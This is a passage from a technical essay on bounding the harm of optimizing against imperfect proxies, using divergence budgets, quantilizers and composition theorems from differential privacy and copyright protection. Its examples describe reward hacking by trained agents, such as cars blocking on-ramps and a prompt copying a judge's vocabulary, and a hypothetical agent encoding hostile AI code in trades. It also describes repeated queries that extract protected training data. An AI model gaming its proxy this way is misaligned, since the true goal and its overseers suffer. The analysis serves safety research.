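
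A similar calculation bounds 1 + χ² by n²/(2n − 1). A limit of one nat therefore allows best-of-2 under max-divergence, best-of-4 under Rényi divergence of order 2, and best-of-6 under KL. Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer scores higher on the proxy than a fresh answer from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 67% for two samples and 86% for six.

Best-of-6 takes a one-in-a-million action at most six times in a million, whichever measure we use. The 9.5% in the table is the worst case over all rules with a KL of one nat, and best-of-6 is far below it. If we record only the KL, we lose the tighter bound that we know holds for best-of-6.

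### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Training a language model against a learned score usually includes a penalty on KL from the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as with stock returns. Their theorem covers a proxy whose scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some rule achieves an average score at least as high as the target while staying within the limit.

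The construction raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest. This raises the average score by roughly c or more. The KL is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the base probability of a score above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/tail) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose the base gives a score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. A rule that produces scores above one million once in 10,000 decisions raises the average to about 150, yet its KL divergence from the base is only 0.003 nats. If those scores are errors, the outputs that received them are no better than usual. The other 99.99% have not changed, so the rule brings no real improvement. Its max-divergence from the base is 32 nats.

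Kwa and colleagues' argument about wasted optimization also applies to harm. If the hidden harm from actions is heavy-tailed under the base, a rule with a tiny KL divergence from the base can cause enormous expected harm.

The standard reply is that bounded or light-tailed errors escape the theorem, and this is correct. It follows from the fact that the exponential tilt is the best rule for a given KL penalty. Put a cost c in place of the proxy, and for every rule μ and every β above zero,

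expected cost under μ ≤ β · KL + β · ln(average under p of e^(c/β)).

If the cost c has a light tail under the base, the average of e^(βc) is finite for some β, and a limit on KL then gives a finite limit on average cost. If the tail is heavy, that average is infinite for every β, so this bound gives no finite limit. Limits on Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 work under weaker conditions. Hölder's inequality, from which Mironov's bound is derived, gives a finite limit on average cost whenever the average of c^(λ/(λ−1)) under the base is finite. At order 2, it is therefore enough for the squared cost to have a finite average, and for max-divergence it is enough for the cost itself to have one.

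Light tails help only modestly, because a finite limit on expected loss can still be far too high. The clerk's $5 million action has a bounded cost, but one nat of KL still permits an expected loss of $476,000.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real scoring models have heavy tails. They examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of text sequences. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, but the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found none that would raise the average score much with only a small KL divergence. Mixing the best text it found into a chat model's output 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02.

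They nevertheless doubt that light tails explain why KL penalties have worked. Their theorem that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens also requires the error to be independent of quality. Suppose instead that true quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the proxy errs only on answers with quality between −1 and 1. If the errors vary more than quality does, the very highest scores come almost entirely from these middling answers, and pushing for still higher scores stops producing better answers. Forcing the proxy into a bounded range also has a drawback, since a trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

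Capping the log ratio does not guarantee a gain in true quality either. A quantilizer accepts only actions above a score threshold, and Kwa and colleagues analyse this kind of selection. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the accepted actions returns to the base level as the threshold rises. A cap on max-divergence limits the harm from a bad proxy, but a designer needs other evidence that the optimization improves true quality.

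### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a condition under which limited optimization does bring a real gain. The paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero under the base policy. It measures departure from that policy using the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there.

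Put both rewards on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover term, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has the same mean and standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of the leftover term by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond that has to come from the true reward:

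true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With r = 0.8 and a Rényi divergence of one nat at order 2, the term after the minus sign is 0.79, so the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the proxy improves by more than 0.79 standard deviations. The proxy can improve by at most 1.31 standard deviations with that χ².

For best-of-n sampling with normally distributed proxy scores and the same correlation, the guaranteed gain rises to about 0.45 standard deviations at five or six samples. It then falls, disappearing beyond about 20 samples, because the average top score grows very slowly with n while √χ² grows roughly like the square root of n. Real quality may well keep improving beyond that, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

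The weak point is the estimate of r. A sample of 10,000 ordinary decisions has a 99% chance of not including the one-in-a-million disaster, in which case the estimate misses the disaster's effect on the correlation. The theorem holds for the true r, which may be close to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several limits in five environments, each with a proxy that causes trouble when an agent maximizes it. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars trained without limits learn to block the highway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moves freely. The other environments are pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained against a small scoring model, with a larger model's score treated as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty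 strength for each method. Where they tested occupancy both with and without actions, the table shows the better result.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
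| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Most of the improvement on insulin comes from measuring occupancy instead of single actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared adds little. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in each choice, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on single-action distributions can guarantee a real gain. Chi-squared has a clear advantage only in the tomato grid, and KL does better on the pandemic task. Using the best penalty strengths also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because a designer who cannot observe the true reward cannot use it to choose them. Chi-squared penalties on occupancy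 worked over a wider range of strengths, which may be their main practical advantage.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, later used the best of these divergence limits as a baseline in the four environments other than the language model. Their method collects preferences between the optimized policy's behaviour and the base policy's, then uses them to correct the proxy. It outperformed the divergence limits in all four environments, but the comparison is uneven because the limits had no access to the extra feedback. The results still show that the limits depend on the quality of the base policy, since they keep the agent near the base policy's behaviour even when that behaviour is poor. In these tests the base policy was often weak, such as one that imitated a few demonstrations.

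### Coverage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) also arrive at chi-squared, by asking how good an answer any method can extract from a base model and an imperfect score. Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient C of a policy μ relative to the base p, which is the average of μ/p under μ and equals 1 + χ². If the score has a root-mean-square error of ε under the base, its average error under the new policy is at most ε√C. When the order-2 Rényi divergence is one nat, C is e, so the average error is at most √e (about 1.65) times ε.

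Something like this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that every method falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of ε√C in some cases. Best-of-n can do worse, with a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even at the ideal n, so an error of 0.001 may lead to a shortfall of something like 0.01. Finding good answers requires more samples, but more samples also turn up more of the scorer's mistakes.

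Their alternative rule maximizes expected proxy minus a penalty on χ². It multiplies each base probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero where this is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, while the exponential tilt's multiplier grows exponentially. If scores span a range R, no answer becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the base distribution. When R/β = 10, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the tilt. A penalty on χ² therefore also usefully limits max-divergence, at least when the rule maximizes the penalized objective exactly.

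In tests of the small model Phi-3-Mini on school math problems, best-of-8,192 with a weak scorer lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong grading hides the chi-squared rule's advantage, because average and maximum coverage are then equal for the ideal policy.

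### Picking the unit for an account

All these measures compare distributions of behaviour, so they apply however the optimization happens. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses KL to compare training, selection among samples and prompt rewriting. Counting edits to a prompt wouldn't work instead, because changing one line can change behaviour a great deal. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on an AI judge's test from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system got no better at identifying defects. Wahi also shows that distance alone does not rank methods by danger. A method can reach a flaw after moving only a short distance from the base, or move far and stay where the proxy is accurate. A divergence limit caps the worst case, but it can't be used to predict what a particular optimizer will do.

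One practical advantage of KL is that anyone who can compute both probabilities can estimate it by averaging log ratios over the rule's outputs. Sampling can't establish the max-divergence, because the action with the largest ratio may never appear in the sample. A limit on max-divergence has to be derived from how the rule works, as it is for quantilizers and best-of-n.

If only a Rényi limit is available, its order λ can be chosen based on how rare the harm is. By Mironov's inequality, a limit of B nats allows the probability of a harmful action with base rate b to grow by a factor of at most e^B · b^(−1/λ). The factor b^(−1/λ) is the extra growth allowed by limiting Rényi divergence instead of max-divergence, and it falls to e once λ reaches ln(1/b). For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, this order is about 14, and a limit of one nat then permits a probability of just under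 seven in a million.

An account can record losses at several orders, which avoids having to choose one in advance. Mironov recorded privacy losses at 13 fixed orders (12 from 1.5 to 64, plus infinity) for up to 100 rounds of three mixed mechanisms. The bounds were nearly identical to those from the best possible order, for baseline risks from one in ten to one in a million.

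## Adding up the measure over a fixed series of decisions

If an agent never makes an action more than e^B times as likely as its base distribution does, then over T decisions it can make a particular course of events at most e^(TB) times as likely. This is basic composition, with the optimizing rule and the base distribution in place of the two neighbouring datasets. A 0.9-quantilizer drops only the lowest-scoring tenth of ordinary actions, but over 100 decisions it can make a course of events about 38,000 times as likely.

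In privacy, advanced composition lowers such totals considerably. It also lowers them for small exponential tilts, but not for quantilizers. An agent that can plan the whole series at once does better than it would with either. In all these cases, the designer fixes the number of decisions and the limit on each in advance.

### The log ratio of a whole history

A history lists everything the agent observes and does, in order. Its probability is a product with two kinds of factor. The environment contributes the probability of each observation given everything before it, and the agent's rule contributes the probability of each action given everything before it. If the base distribution made the decisions instead, only the action probabilities would change. Dividing one product by the other therefore cancels the environment's factors, and taking the logarithm gives

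log ratio of the history = sum over t of ln(μ(aₜ | past) / p(aₜ | past)).

Anyone who can compute the action probabilities under the rule and under the base can compute this sum without a model of the world, because the environment's factors cancel. They cancel only if the environment responds only to the agent's actions. If customers behave differently once they learn that software has replaced the clerk, the factors no longer match, and the sum leaves out that difference.

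The bound on harm follows as it did for one decision. Let c be any non-negative cost that depends on the history, and let Bₜ be the upper limit on the log ratio of decision t, whatever happened earlier. Then

expected cost under μ ≤ e^(B₁ + … + B_T) · expected cost under p.

For T decisions by a q-quantilizer, the factor is (1/q)^T. Because c can depend on the whole history, the bound covers harms that no single action causes. The worst case is when all the cost falls on histories in which every action comes from the top fraction q.

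### Taylor's two games

MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly, and Taylor gives a small example. An agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly. If the agent 12.5%-quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always lie between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so if these pairs and no others are harmful, the expected harm is 64 times the base level.

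The agent could instead rank pairs of numbers by their sum and pick at random from the best 12.5% of pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5. Harmful pairs make up an eighth of this set, so the agent picks one an eighth of the time, which is 8 times as often as the base does.

Quantilizing separately gives a higher average total in this example, 1.875 against 1.667, but it permits a much larger factor. If both methods are held to a factor of 8, separate quantilizers each keep the top 35% and average 1.646 in total. Choosing pairs is then better by only 0.02, though the advantage grows with the number of decisions.

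### When costs simply add

The factor of 64 arises because the harm depends on both numbers together. Suppose instead that each game causes its own harm and the total harm is the sum. Quantilizing raises the expected harm of each game by a factor of at most 1/q, so it raises the expected total by at most the same factor. This holds for any number of such games. If a clerk's choices each carry an average hidden loss of $5, the clerk loses $5,000 on average over 1,000 choices, and a 0.1-quantilizer would lose at most $50,000 on average. If harms add in this way, a limit on each decision is enough, and the series needs no separate budget.

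Taylor gives a second example to show how dangerous that assumption can be. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the two are equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The agent could choose trades that spell out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if costs were additive, the agent would be at most twice as costly as random trading.

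Summing the log ratios reveals the plan. Each chosen trade has a log ratio of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so dictating a million of them takes about 693,000 nats. An agent limited to a total of 5 nats could make this sequence at most about 148 times as likely as it would be by chance, and its probability would still be negligible.

Taylor notes that an agent quantilizing each trade for profit wouldn't write such a program, so the example shows only that the additive assumption doesn't rule one out. The budget is at the other extreme because it guards against every possible combination of actions, though the vast majority are harmless. Taylor asked for a condition on costs between these extremes. One candidate lets an action's cost depend on the current state of the world, which requires the tools for adaptive choices.

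### Why quantilizers gain nothing from advanced composition

Advanced composition works because privacy losses vary and partly cancel, but a quantilizer's log ratio doesn't vary. Every action it keeps is 1/q times as likely as under the base (apart from an action that straddles the cut-off), so the log ratio is ln(1/q) every time. After T decisions, the total is T · ln(1/q) in every history the quantilizer can produce, so allowing the bound to fail with a small probability δ doesn't tighten it.

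The proof of advanced composition fails for a quantilizer at the step that bounds the average log ratio. That step requires e^(−L), where L is the log ratio, to average 1 over the rule's own choices. For a quantilizer, e^(−L) is always q, and the missing 1 − q is the base probability of the actions it dropped. A rule can therefore benefit from averaging only if it makes unattractive actions less likely without excluding them.

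### Small tilts do average out

The exponential tilt meets this requirement. With f(a) as the proxy score and Z as the normalizing constant, its log ratio is

L(a) = f(a)/β − ln Z.

The term ln Z is the same for every action, so if the proxy scores span a range R, all the log ratios lie in an interval of length η = R/β.

Privacy researchers had already studied this property because the exponential mechanism has it too. For two neighbouring datasets, the log ratio of an option's probabilities is the scaled difference between its two quality scores plus a constant, so it stays within an interval of fixed length. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, call this property bounded range. We can apply their result here by letting the second dataset give every option the same score. On that dataset the mechanism samples from its base measure, so comparing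 the two datasets means comparing a tilt with its base.

The average log ratio is the KL divergence, and the argument from Hoeffding's lemma that limits the mean privacy loss to ε²/2 also limits this average. The privacy loss lies in an interval of length 2ε and the tilt's log ratio in one of length η, so η/2 takes the place of ε. The argument also needs e^(−L) to average 1 over the rule's own choices, which it does because the tilt keeps every action that the base allows. Therefore

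KL(μ‖p) ≤ η²/8.

At η = 0.1 this is 0.00125 nats, an eightieth of the largest log ratio that an interval of that length allows.

For T tilts, the averages sum to at most Tη²/8. The deviations from them form a martingale, as in the proof of advanced composition, but each step now varies within an interval of length η. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, give a general formula for mixed series of private algorithms. When every step has bounded range, it reduces to

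total ≤ Tη²/8 + η · √(T · ln(1/δ)/2),

a limit that fails with probability at most δ. The formula remains valid if each tilt depends on earlier results, as long as its η was fixed beforehand.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, calculated that the same privacy budget allows about four times as many exponential mechanisms as general private algorithms, if the analyst chooses them all in advance. The interval is half as wide for exponential mechanisms, which halves the allowance for chance. Because that allowance grows with the square root of the number of queries, about four times as many fit within the budget. An analyst who chooses the mechanisms one by one can cause a somewhat larger total loss. For general private algorithms with fixed limits, the optimal total is the same either way.

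Averaging only helps when the individual steps are small. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of systems that look up private documents to answer questions, reports that 100 answers with ε = 1 each have an optimal total of about 83.5 instead of 100, at a δ of one in a million. At the limits of 5 to 10 per answer that it lists for existing systems, the saving is less than a thousandth. An agent that optimizes hard at every step would similarly gain little from averaging.

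### Five nats spent in three ways

The comparison below is a new calculation, not a published result. It shows how far the total proxy score can rise above the base average when the designer limits the total log ratio over the series to 5 nats, so that no history becomes more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. For the tilts, this limit may fail with a probability δ of one in a billion. The calculation assumes that at every decision the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the decisions don't affect one another. The base distribution therefore averages half a point per decision.

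With separate quantilizers, each of 100 decisions gets 0.05 nats. Since ln(1/q) = 0.05, q is 0.951, and each quantilizer drops only the lowest-scoring 5% of actions. The remaining actions have an average score of 1 − q/2, 0.024 above the base average, so the gain over the series is 2.4 points. With 10,000 decisions, each gets 0.0005 nats, and the total gain is about 2.5. More decisions can't raise the total above 2.5, because the gain per decision, (1 − q)/2, is never more than half of ln(1/q), and the ln(1/q) terms sum to 5 nats.

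For the tilts, setting the formula above equal to 5 gives η = 0.147 for 100 decisions and 0.0147 for 10,000. A small tilt raises the average score by η times the variance of the scores, which is 1/12 here, so the total gain is 1.2 points over 100 decisions and 12 points over 10,000. The averages account for only 0.27 of the 5 nats, and the remaining 4.73 are an allowance for chance.

The agent can also quantilize the series as a whole. It ranks complete series by their total score and picks at random from the top e^−5 of them, or one in 148. The total score under the base is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(T/12), which is 2.9 for 100 decisions and 28.9 for 10,000. The top 1/148 of a normal distribution averages 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average gain is about 8 for 100 decisions and 81 for 10,000.

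| Way of spending 5 nats | Setting, 100 decisions | Gain | Setting, 10,000 decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantilizers | q = 0.951 each | 2.4 | q = 0.9995 each | 2.5 |
| Separate tilts (δ = 10^−9) | η = 0.147 each | 1.2 | η = 0.0147 each | 12 |
| One quantilizer for the series | q = 0.0067 | 8 | q = 0.0067 | 81 |

The tilts overtake the separate quantilizers after a little more than 400 decisions. More exact accounting would improve the tilts' results, because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the widest possible variation, in which all scores are either 0 or 1. If the designer knows that the scores are evenly spread, the variance is a third as large, and the same argument permits gains of 2.1 and 21. A softened quantilizer, which slightly raises the probability of the better half of the actions and slightly lowers that of the rest, would also benefit from averaging. It would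 gain about 1.8 and 18 within the same 5 nats.

Ranking complete series works best because it allows a series to contain many poor choices as long as its total score is high. Separate quantilizers use up the budget by excluding every series with even one choice from the bottom of its range, and most of those exclusions barely affect the total score. A simple way to approximate the ranking is for the agent to draw 148 complete series from the base and take the one with the highest score. This uses at most ln 148 ≈ 5 nats and gains about 7.6 and 76 points.

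It has to sample those series before acting on any of them. This is easy for a document, but a year of trading is hard to sample because the history includes the market's reactions, and simulating them wrongly would make the ranking unreliable.

A limit on the whole series also doesn't guarantee anything about what happens partway through. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) gives an example in which the base takes an unusual first step one time in a million, and follows it with a particular second step one time in a thousand. A rule draws two complete series. If either contains that pair of steps, the rule serves it, and otherwise it serves an ordinary series if it drew one. The rule at most doubles the pair's probability, so the pair remains extremely rare. But once the unusual first step has occurred, the second follows with a probability of 99.95% instead of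 0.1%, so someone who has seen the first step can't rely on the factor of two.

A fixed total keeps an agent close to the base at most decisions in a long series, whichever method it uses. Vijayavallabh proves that if the total KL is at most K, the expected number of decisions with a KL above e is at most K/e. With a total of 5 nats over 10,000 decisions, the agent therefore departs from the base by more than 0.01 nats at no more than 500 decisions on average.

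### The price of a small failure probability

The tilts in the table beat the separate quantilizers over 10,000 decisions only because the designer accepts a δ of one in a billion. With δ = 0, their total gain would be about 0.8 points for either length, a third of what separate quantilizers achieve. The bound on harm changes accordingly:

expected cost under μ ≤ e⁵ · expected cost under p + δ · (largest possible cost).

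In privacy, δ usually stands for a small chance of exposing people's data. For an agent that can cause a catastrophe, the δ term may matter more than everything else. If a catastrophe is as bad as losing a trillion points, the δ term allows an expected loss of 1,000 points in return for a gain about 10 points higher than the separate quantilizers achieve. If a million copies of the agent each run such a series, their δs add up to one in a thousand. If the possible loss has no upper limit, the bound gives no assurance.

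The proxy is also least trustworthy on the exceptional histories. A tilt's log ratio rises with the proxy score, so a history exceeds 5 nats exactly when its total score is extremely high. Such scores are rare under the base, and the designer has little evidence that they reflect anything good.

One reasonable reply is that shrinking δ reduces the gain only modestly. The formula depends on δ only through the square root of ln(1/δ), so lowering δ from 10^−9 to 10^−18 reduces the gain over 10,000 decisions from 12 points to 8.9. In the example, the expected loss that the δ term permits falls from 1,000 points to a millionth of a point. This answers the objection in theory, but a probability of 10^−18 means little if the sampling software is far more likely to have a fault.

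A designer can also avoid δ by keeping the account in Rényi divergences. As Rogers and Steinke show, bounded range implies concentrated privacy with ρ = η²/8. T tilts therefore have a total ρ of Tη²/8, which is 0.27 in the comparison above, and their Rényi divergence from the base is at most λρ at every order λ. Inserting this into Mironov's inequality and choosing the best order gives, for a harmful event with base probability b,

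probability under the tilts ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/b) − √ρ)²),

provided ln(1/b) is larger than ρ. An event with a base probability of one in a million can become at most 36 times as likely. For one in 10^12 the factor is about 180, and for one in 10^20 it is about 880. The guarantee weakens as events become rarer, but it never stops at a fixed floor as a bound with δ does. For a one-in-10^12 catastrophe, this account limits the probability to 1.8 × 10^−10, whereas the δ in the earlier bound alone contributes 10^−9.

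### A copyright guarantee with the same form

Research on copyright has already put limits of this kind on language models. A model may reproduce protected text from its training data, and a company would like a guarantee that it seldom does. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a safe model that never had access to the work in question. The model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from that of the safe model by at most k bits. If the measure is the max-divergence, then for every event E

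Pr[E under the model] ≤ 2^k · Pr[E under the safe model].

This is the same cap as the quantilizer's, with the safe model as the base distribution. A safe model is extremely unlikely to produce a long copyrighted passage by chance, so the probability of copying stays tiny even when k is sizeable. A few leaked bits can breach someone's privacy, as Vyas and colleagues point out, but are unlikely to infringe a copyright. Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on KL divergence. It holds if the log ratio stays near its average except with probability δ, and it adds δ to the bound.

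A language model writes one token at a time, so a single answer is a series of decisions. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) sets a total KL budget for this series. At each token, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the distributions from the safe model and a stronger model trained on mixed data. It chooses the weight to keep the result within that token's allowance, and carries any unused allowance over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like text that the stronger model has memorized, the method deducts from the budget before the answer begins. The whole answer stays within the total because the KL of a series is the sum of the average KLs of its steps. The method removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the stronger model and the safe one. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a stronger one of 70 billion, generation took 1.1 times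 as long.

The total can be calculated correctly and still be too large to exclude anything. A passage that the safe model produces with probability e^−S has a surprisal of S nats. A rule that always outputs this passage has a log ratio of exactly S, so a budget of S nats or more permits that rule. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is the same for KL, max-divergence and every Rényi order in between. Below the threshold, the measures differ greatly. With a budget of S/2, KL still allows the passage about half the time, while max-divergence limits its probability to e^(−S/2).

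The setting used by He and colleagues allows 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for a 200-token answer. The median surprisal of a protected 50-token excerpt is about 160 nats. The budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested, so the guarantee excluded none of them. An allowance of 0.5 nats per token would limit the probability of the median excerpt to 63%. Longer answers don't help, because a protected work's surprisal and the budget both grow in proportion to its length. In practice, the method prevented copying at lower settings, and the model began to reproduce protected passages only at allowances where the guarantee already excluded nothing.

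Choosing among complete drafts uses far fewer nats than token-by-token control, as in the comparison of three ways to use 5 nats. Drawing 64 answers from the safe model and serving one of them uses at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, regardless of the answers' length or how the choice is made. The median excerpt then has a probability below 10^−67. However, every draft comes from the safe model, so the answer can be no better than that model's best attempts. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks has 7 billion parameters. The drafts took about 22 times as much computation as token-by-token control on a server that runs only the safe model. With equal computation, choosing among drafts produced worse answers.

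### Many questions to the same model

Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, but users ask many questions. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user recover its entire training set. The construction, which resembles Taylor's trading example, represents the training data as a string of bits. The safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, while the dangerous model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of the data. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the coin flip, so the dangerous model is near access-free with k = 1, but a user who asks for every bit in turn recovers all the training data.

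A smaller k only slows this down. For k below 1, Cohen's model gives the correct bit slightly more than half the time, so the user repeats each question and takes the majority answer. At k = 0.1, an answer is correct 53.6% of the time, and about 5,300 repetitions per bit are enough to recover a whole text of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, with 99% probability. The basic rule counts the 5,300 repetitions for one bit of text as 530 bits. Their average log ratios add up to only about 20 bits, because most of the positive and negative log ratios cancel, but 20 bits is still more than enough to reveal one bit.

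These results are consistent with the sum over a history. In the model with k = 1, recovering L bits takes L questions, and their total log ratio is L bits, which equals the surprisal of the data under coin flips. The limit for one answer doesn't apply to the whole conversation.

Cohen also shows that a single prompt can be enough to reproduce a memorized work if k depends on the prompt. The main method of Vyas and colleagues splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half and gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If one model always produces a memorized work for some prompt and the other gives that work a tiny but positive probability, every other output gets a probability of zero. After rescaling, the combined model outputs the work with certainty. The guarantee remains formally true because k for that prompt is enormous.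 A designer who wants to add up limits over a series therefore needs a limit that holds for every prompt.

Li, Shen and Kawaguchi found some experimental evidence of the same weakness. They repeatedly prompted a protected image model and kept the output closest to a target work. The rate of infringing images rose from 0.40% to 13.64% with the work's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially constructed prompts. Cohen considers this good but not conclusive evidence, because the protection they tested differed from the published algorithm.

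How fast the risk grows depends on whether a single answer can do the harm. Vijayavallabh considers a system that draws 64 drafts for every question and serves one. The chance that any single answer contains the median protected excerpt grows only in proportion to the number of questions, and stays below 10^−60 after 10,000 of them. But a user could also assemble the excerpt from pieces in different answers, with the help of the program that picks the drafts. The only limit on this is a bound that grows by 4.16 nats per question and nearly reaches the excerpt's surprisal after 38 questions. To guarantee protection, the operator would have to stop there, counting the questions of all users who might pool their answers. Such a scheme is unlikely if the selection program is trustworthy, but the operator can't use this mathematics to verify that it is.

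Differentially private training avoids this problem because it protects the model itself instead of its answers. Each question only processes a model that already satisfies the guarantee, so asking more questions uses no more of the privacy budget. Cohen proves that such training protects users who would be unlikely to copy even with a model that had never seen the work, provided that no protected expression occurs in more than one training item. That condition is unrealistic for the huge datasets companies use to train large models, but it may be achievable for the smaller ones used in fine-tuning.

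An optimizer can similarly do all its optimization in one initial choice. Suppose an employer picks the best of 148 randomly drawn clerks by any test and then lets that clerk work undisturbed for years. Compared with drawing one clerk at random, this choice makes any history at most 148 times as likely, so the measure is about 5 nats however many decisions follow. This requires a base distribution that describes one random clerk doing all the work. If the employer uses later results to choose again, the new choice adds to the total.

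## Keeping the account when each choice depends on earlier results

A designer who divides 5 nats equally among 100 decisions gives each one 0.05 nats. Suppose only five of the decisions matter, and nobody can tell in advance which. If the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with 0.05 nats gains 0.024 points on each of the five. An agent that saved its 5 nats for those decisions and used one on each would gain 0.316 points per decision, 13 times as much. But it would have to choose how much to use after seeing earlier results, and the composition theorems for a fixed series don't cover that.

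Those theorems let an analyst choose each query based on earlier answers, as long as the limit on each query was fixed beforehand. *Adaptive Privacy Budgeting* (Liang and Yi, 2026) describes the freedom to choose the limits too as a higher level of adaptivity, usually called fully adaptive composition. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) explains why analysts want it. An analyst who learns that one more computation will settle the question should be able to use the whole remaining privacy budget on it, and one who is making slow progress should be able to spread the remainder over more queries. Choosing to stop early also counts as adapting the limits, because it amounts to setting all later limits to zero.

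### Filters and odometers

Rogers, Roth and colleagues first studied this setting in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). They noticed that it isn't clear what differential privacy means there. An analyst who keeps asking until some answer passes a threshold might ask any number of questions, so no ε chosen beforehand describes the session. The paper defines two procedures to deal with this.

A privacy filter starts with a fixed total limit, ε and δ. Before each query, the analyst announces that query's limits. Based on all the limits announced so far, including the new ones, the filter either lets the query run or ends the session. The filter is valid if, whatever strategy the analyst follows, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε before the session ends is at most δ.

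An odometer has no preset total. After every query, it gives an upper bound on the loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds are correct. Liang and Yi call this guarantee weak because people learn about a loss only after it has happened. A filter is therefore the relevant tool for limiting harm.

The basic rule works for both. The analyst adds up the εs actually used, and a filter ends the session before their sum exceeds the allowed total. The bound holds for every possible sequence of choices and results, so an analyst can't exceed it by exploiting lucky results.

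The advanced rule needs more care when the analyst can stop at will. The number of queries that ran can't simply be put into the 2010 formula, because the formula's allowance for chance assumes a number chosen in advance. An analyst can watch the answers and stop just when the loss looks unusually high, and a random walk that goes on long enough will eventually rise above any fixed number of standard deviations. Rogers and colleagues use such an analyst to prove that every odometer needs a larger allowance, one that grows like √ln(ln(n)/δ) instead of √ln(1/δ), where n is the number of records. With a million records and a δ of one in a billion, that is about 6% more, ignoring constants.

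A filter avoids this drawback because its fixed total limits how much the privacy loss can vary over the whole session, however the analyst divides it up.

### Adaptive spending at no extra cost

The filter that Rogers and colleagues built for advanced composition was valid but wasteful. With a total ε of 5.3 and a δ of 0.00001, their formula would stop the hospital after 45 queries at ε = 0.1. The filter of Whitehouse and colleagues allows 100, as many as the simple conversion from concentrated privacy allows when all the limits are fixed in advance. For queries with δ = 0, it continues as long as

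√(2 ln(1/δ) · S) + S/2 ≤ total ε,

where S is the sum of the squared εs, including that of the next query. The proof uses S as a clock, in place of the number of queries. An analyst who takes larger or smaller steps changes only how fast the clock runs, and the filter always stops it at the same reading.

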